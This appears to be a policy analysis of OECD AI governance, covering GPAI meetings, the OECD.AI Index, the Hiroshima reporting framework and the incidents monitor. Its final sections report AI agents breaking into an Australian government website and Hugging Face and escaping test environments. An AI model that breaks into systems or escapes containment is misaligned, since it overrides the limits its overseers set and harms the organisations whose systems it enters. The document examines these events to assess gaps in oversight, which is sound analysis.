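In May 2025 Slovakia, GPAI's co-chair that year, was planning a GPAI summit for 25 and 26 November, with a GPAI Council meeting and a "Bratislava Declaration" for ministers to adopt (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025). The Council meeting doesn't appear to have taken place. Bratislava hosted an AI forum that week, but Slovakia's education ministry organised it with the OECD and it focused on education (Ščepánová, *BratislavAI Forum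 2025*, 2025). Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, lists the forum's three main events, and none is a GPAI Council meeting.

GPAI's ministers met in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before an international AI summit there. France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia, and also invited ministers from some 20 other states. Outsourcing Today calls it a ministerial meeting, not a Council. As of June 2026, the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* list included no declaration from the meeting and still ended with the one from Belgrade.

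It seems that no formal Council met in 2025 and that the yearly declaration lapsed. This broke no rule, because the concept note only "envisioned" a declaration and lets members change how often the Council meets. It is not clear why the Bratislava plan fell through.

The Council met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. India hosted the meeting, and ministers from South Korea and Singapore chaired it. IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026) names the two countries as GPAI's co-chairs for 2026. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary instead of a declaration, perhaps because adoption in Belgrade had been slow and chairs can publish a summary without every government approving each line.

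In the summary, GPAI (2026) lists ministers' priorities for future work, including more analysis of agentic AI, a study of AI in agriculture, a policy toolkit for non-member countries, better tracking of national policies and wider company reporting. Ministers also praised GPAI for connecting research with policy. The summary refers to the Belgrade Declaration as GPAI's guide, which is consistent with there having been no declaration in 2025.

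The Plenary has met more regularly than the Council. It met in November 2024 and in June and November 2025. At its meeting in Paris from 9 to 11 June 2026, members reviewed progress on the work plan and discussed future activities. NICT calls that meeting the fifth, so there was probably one more in the year before it. The Plenary approves the programme and the reports, so GPAI can keep working in a year when ministers adopt nothing. It is due to choose the chairs for 2027 at its last meeting of 2026.

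The United States sent a delegation to Belgrade, and the OECD still listed it as a member in July 2026, though the listing does not show how active the country is.

### A Chinese-led alternative

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in the city. China had proposed it a year earlier to promote co-operation on AI and its global governance. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the founding members include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as two GPAI members, Brazil and Serbia. Other GPAI members may also have signed, since the article does not name the 10 African and 12 Asian signatories.

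Brazil and Serbia make up a quarter of GPAI's non-OECD member countries, and both have been active in it. Serbia chaired the Belgrade Council, and Brazil hosted the centres' workshop two months before the signing. The concept note doesn't prevent members from joining other AI bodies, so both could stay in GPAI. But the United States joined GPAI in 2020 partly to counter China, and every GPAI decision now needs the agreement of two founding members of a Chinese-led organisation.

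## Applying the Principles and checking whether it has been done

Each government that adheres to the Recommendation has to work out for itself what the ten principles require. Most start with a national AI strategy and then decide who will carry it out. The OECD found in its first report on implementation that some governments put an existing ministry in charge and others set up new bodies. Digital Watch's *OECD issues report on state of implementation of AI principles* summarises that report.

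The United Kingdom left existing regulators to apply its AI principles. Its 2023 policy paper drew on the OECD's values to set out five, and the first is "safety, security and robustness". The medicines regulator would work out what robustness means for diagnostic software, and the financial regulator would do the same for programs that approve loans.

To help the many governments with less experience to build on, the OECD launched the AI Policy Toolkit in June 2026. A government can use this online guide to map its existing policies, choose priorities and look up what other countries have done. An OECD blog post proposes judging the toolkit by whether, by mid-2027, there are concrete cases in which it "moved a country from principle to practice".

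### What governments have announced

The OECD also runs a public database of national AI policies, and governments supply the entries. By 2023 it held about 1,000 initiatives from some 70 countries and territories, including strategies, laws, research grants and advisory councils. It is useful for finding out what a government has announced and for borrowing ideas.

It's much less useful for judging whether a policy works. A law that binds a whole industry and a small grant programme each count as one initiative, so a country's total is a poor guide to how much that country has done. Governments also have more reason to report a new programme than to report that an old one failed.

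Countries have probably announced much more than they have done. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*, the OECD's 2025 review of digital government found that countries tended to do better at setting direction than at implementation and monitoring. The review covers much more than AI.

### The OECD.AI Index

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published the OECD.AI Index, which uses statistics to compare how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. The OECD had planned to use the Index in the 2024 review of the Principles, but it came out 21 months after ministers adopted the revised text.

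The Index has five components, one for each of the five recommendations to governments. The components are divided into narrower subjects, each with one or more indicators. There are 28 indicators in all (OECD, 2026).

To turn the indicators into scores, the OECD converts figures in different units to a common scale, weights them and combines them. Where a country's figure is missing, the OECD estimates it.

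The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Suppose that country A scores 0.9 on research and 0.3 on skills, while country B scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, A is ahead by 0.6 to 0.5. If skills carry three-quarters of the weight, A's score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, and B is ahead. (These numbers are invented, and the Index combines many more.)

The OECD therefore warns that the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and is not an absolute measure of implementation. It also advises caution in comparing one year with the next, because the indicators and data may change.

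The Index has two larger gaps. It covers only OECD members, which leaves out the ten other adherents, including Brazil, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, though the OECD hopes to add them as data become available. It also has no component that corresponds to the five values, although the OECD describes it as anchored in all ten principles. A government could score well for funding research and training workers while its own agencies used unfair or unreliable software.

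### Independent ratings and the question of effect

Outside organisations rank countries, and their results differ. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, rates 80 countries. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are rated highest. The British consultancy Oxford Insights ranked the United States first and South Korea eighth in its 2025 index of government readiness for AI, according to The Asia Business Daily. But South Korea scored higher than the United States on policy capability, with 96 points, and the United Kingdom scored the maximum of 100.

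Much of the disagreement comes from what each index measures. Oxford Insights assesses how ready a government is to use AI, which depends partly on infrastructure. CAIDP focuses more on rights and democratic values, so it is closer to the half of the Principles that the OECD.AI Index leaves out. However, part of a country's CAIDP rating is credit for endorsing the OECD AI Principles.

None of these ratings can show that the Principles led a government to do something it would not have done otherwise. That is hard to establish because some governments had AI strategies before the Principles existed. Canada and China both published theirs in 2017, two years before the Principles, and China has never adhered to them.

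Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that national AI strategies have continued to spread, particularly among lower-income economies. Few of those countries adhere to the Principles. In the United States, which has adhered since 2019, federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, and the Principles allow both.

The most direct evidence that the Principles have had an effect is still the OECD's December 2023 questionnaire, in which most adherents reported that adhering had helped them. They were assessing a commitment they had chosen to make, so they had some reason to answer favourably.

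### What companies report

Through the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD asks organisations to describe how they follow the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 adopted in 2023. The code lists 11 actions and builds on the Principles. The framework is open only to organisations based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or another adherent, which rules out companies based in China.

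The framework opened in February 2025 with 39 questions on seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about AI systems
- internal governance and the handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety
- wider benefits to society

The OECD published 25 reports that year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 for Brookings. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and 18 of the organisations had at least 250 employees. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. Google also took part, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

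The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 organisations in the first round. According to Zawya's summary, it found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify", and that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Some leading model developers relied heavily on links to their own policy documents.

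The questions were part of the problem. Many covered whether an organisation did something but not how, and some companies were unsure whether to write about one AI system or the whole organisation. Thirteen wrote about the organisation, one wrote mainly about specific models, and ten covered both. This freedom made it easier for very different organisations to take part but harder to compare them.

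Version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, addresses some of these complaints. It combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. It also distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI, and it includes direct questions about AI agents.

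By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports under the new version. France, which held the G7 presidency, went from no reports in 2025 to ten, more than any other country. Japan had eight and the United States seven. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, do not appear on the list for either year. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, but fewer than half had done so by 19 November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. They can still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

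The first results on AI agents are mixed. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or use agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks, and 16 explained how they manage those risks over an agent's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent is connected to, although its power to do harm depends largely on those connections. Organisations may do more or less than they report.

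According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat confirms that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but does not assess the substance of its answers. Organisations must attest that their information is accurate, and the OECD may remove one whose conduct does not match its report. Because the OECD does not check the answers, it would probably learn of a mismatch only if someone else exposed it.

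### Counting harm in the news

If the Principles work, AI should cause less harm than it would without them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news of such harm. The OECD defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

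The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how cases enter the monitor. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They also check the individual articles, label each case and merge duplicates. The methodology gives two figures for the number of cases left after this process, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

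In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 cases, some of which stretched the definitions of "incident" and "hazard". The listed hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. One listed incident was an AI deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which he recovered.

The size of the count depends on three things:

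number of cases = harmful or hazardous events × share that the press covers × share that the software picks up

If newspapers cover twice as large a share of AI mishaps, the OECD's count doubles even if the number of mishaps stays the same. Changing the software can also change the count. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases to keep the series consistent.

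News coverage is also uneven. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the press prioritized different AI risks in each of the six countries it studied. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. These shifts in coverage may or may not reflect changes in actual harm.

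Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the separate AI Incident Database also rose, by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were recorded in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But that database relies on news reports too, so the rise could reflect the same growth in coverage.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't prove that AI has become safer. The share would also fall if harm grew more slowly than coverage of new products and investment. The OECD's incident monitor is more useful as a collection of cases to study than as a measure of how much harm AI does.

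### Laws that use the OECD definition

The OECD's clearest influence on law is its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both use it, though the EU made autonomy part of the core definition, while the OECD only notes that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are.

In the United States, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defined AI in nearly the same words as the OECD's 2019 definition. Colorado's 2024 AI law and SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, use language close to the OECD's newer definition.

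This is real influence, and it fits recommendation 2.3, on interoperable rules, because a company can more easily follow the law in several places if "AI system" means roughly the same thing in all of them. The influence may have run both ways, since the OECD revised its definition while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

However, a definition only determines what a law applies to. The American act of 2020 used the OECD's definition to organise research, while the EU used it to ban some kinds of AI and regulate others. Neither the research programme nor the bans follow from the definition, so its spread is weak evidence that governments have also adopted the ten principles.

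### Following one principle through to an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Australia's health department. Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, should prevent this sort of failure.

Australia is an OECD member, so the OECD.AI Index covers it, but no component of the Index measures robustness. Public money for safety research could count under recommendation 2.1, and rules on testing could count under 2.3. Neither would show whether the AI systems Australians encounter are secure, and in this case the agent came from an American company.

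OpenAI's own account should be more informative. The OECD published the company's second report under the Hiroshima framework on 2 October 2026, about four months after the breach, without checking its contents. Organisations use the framework to report how they identify and manage the risks of agents, but it does not include a test of how well those methods work.

The incidents monitor does include the breach, in a case linked to robustness and accountability. The case is dated 10 November, which is when the Australian government responded, not when the breach happened. A language model made the link from news articles, so it cannot replace an investigation into why the agent behaved as it did.

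On 4 December the OECD published a blog post, which gives its writers' own views, about escapes from test environments by agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The post argued that governments often cannot estimate how likely such events are or how much damage they would do, partly because behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. It suggested making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and staying ready to adapt.

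That advice is sensible, but it also shows why principle 1.4 is hard to apply. The principle says a system should pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risk. Someone has to judge what is unreasonable, which is hard if nobody can estimate the risk.

No one at the OECD has the job of comparing a company's report with incidents involving that company, and in Meta's case there is no report to compare.

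National laws have only partly filled this gap. After OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Californian officials found that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In November Australia announced an AI safety regulator that will be able to demand rapid incident reports and impose penalties.
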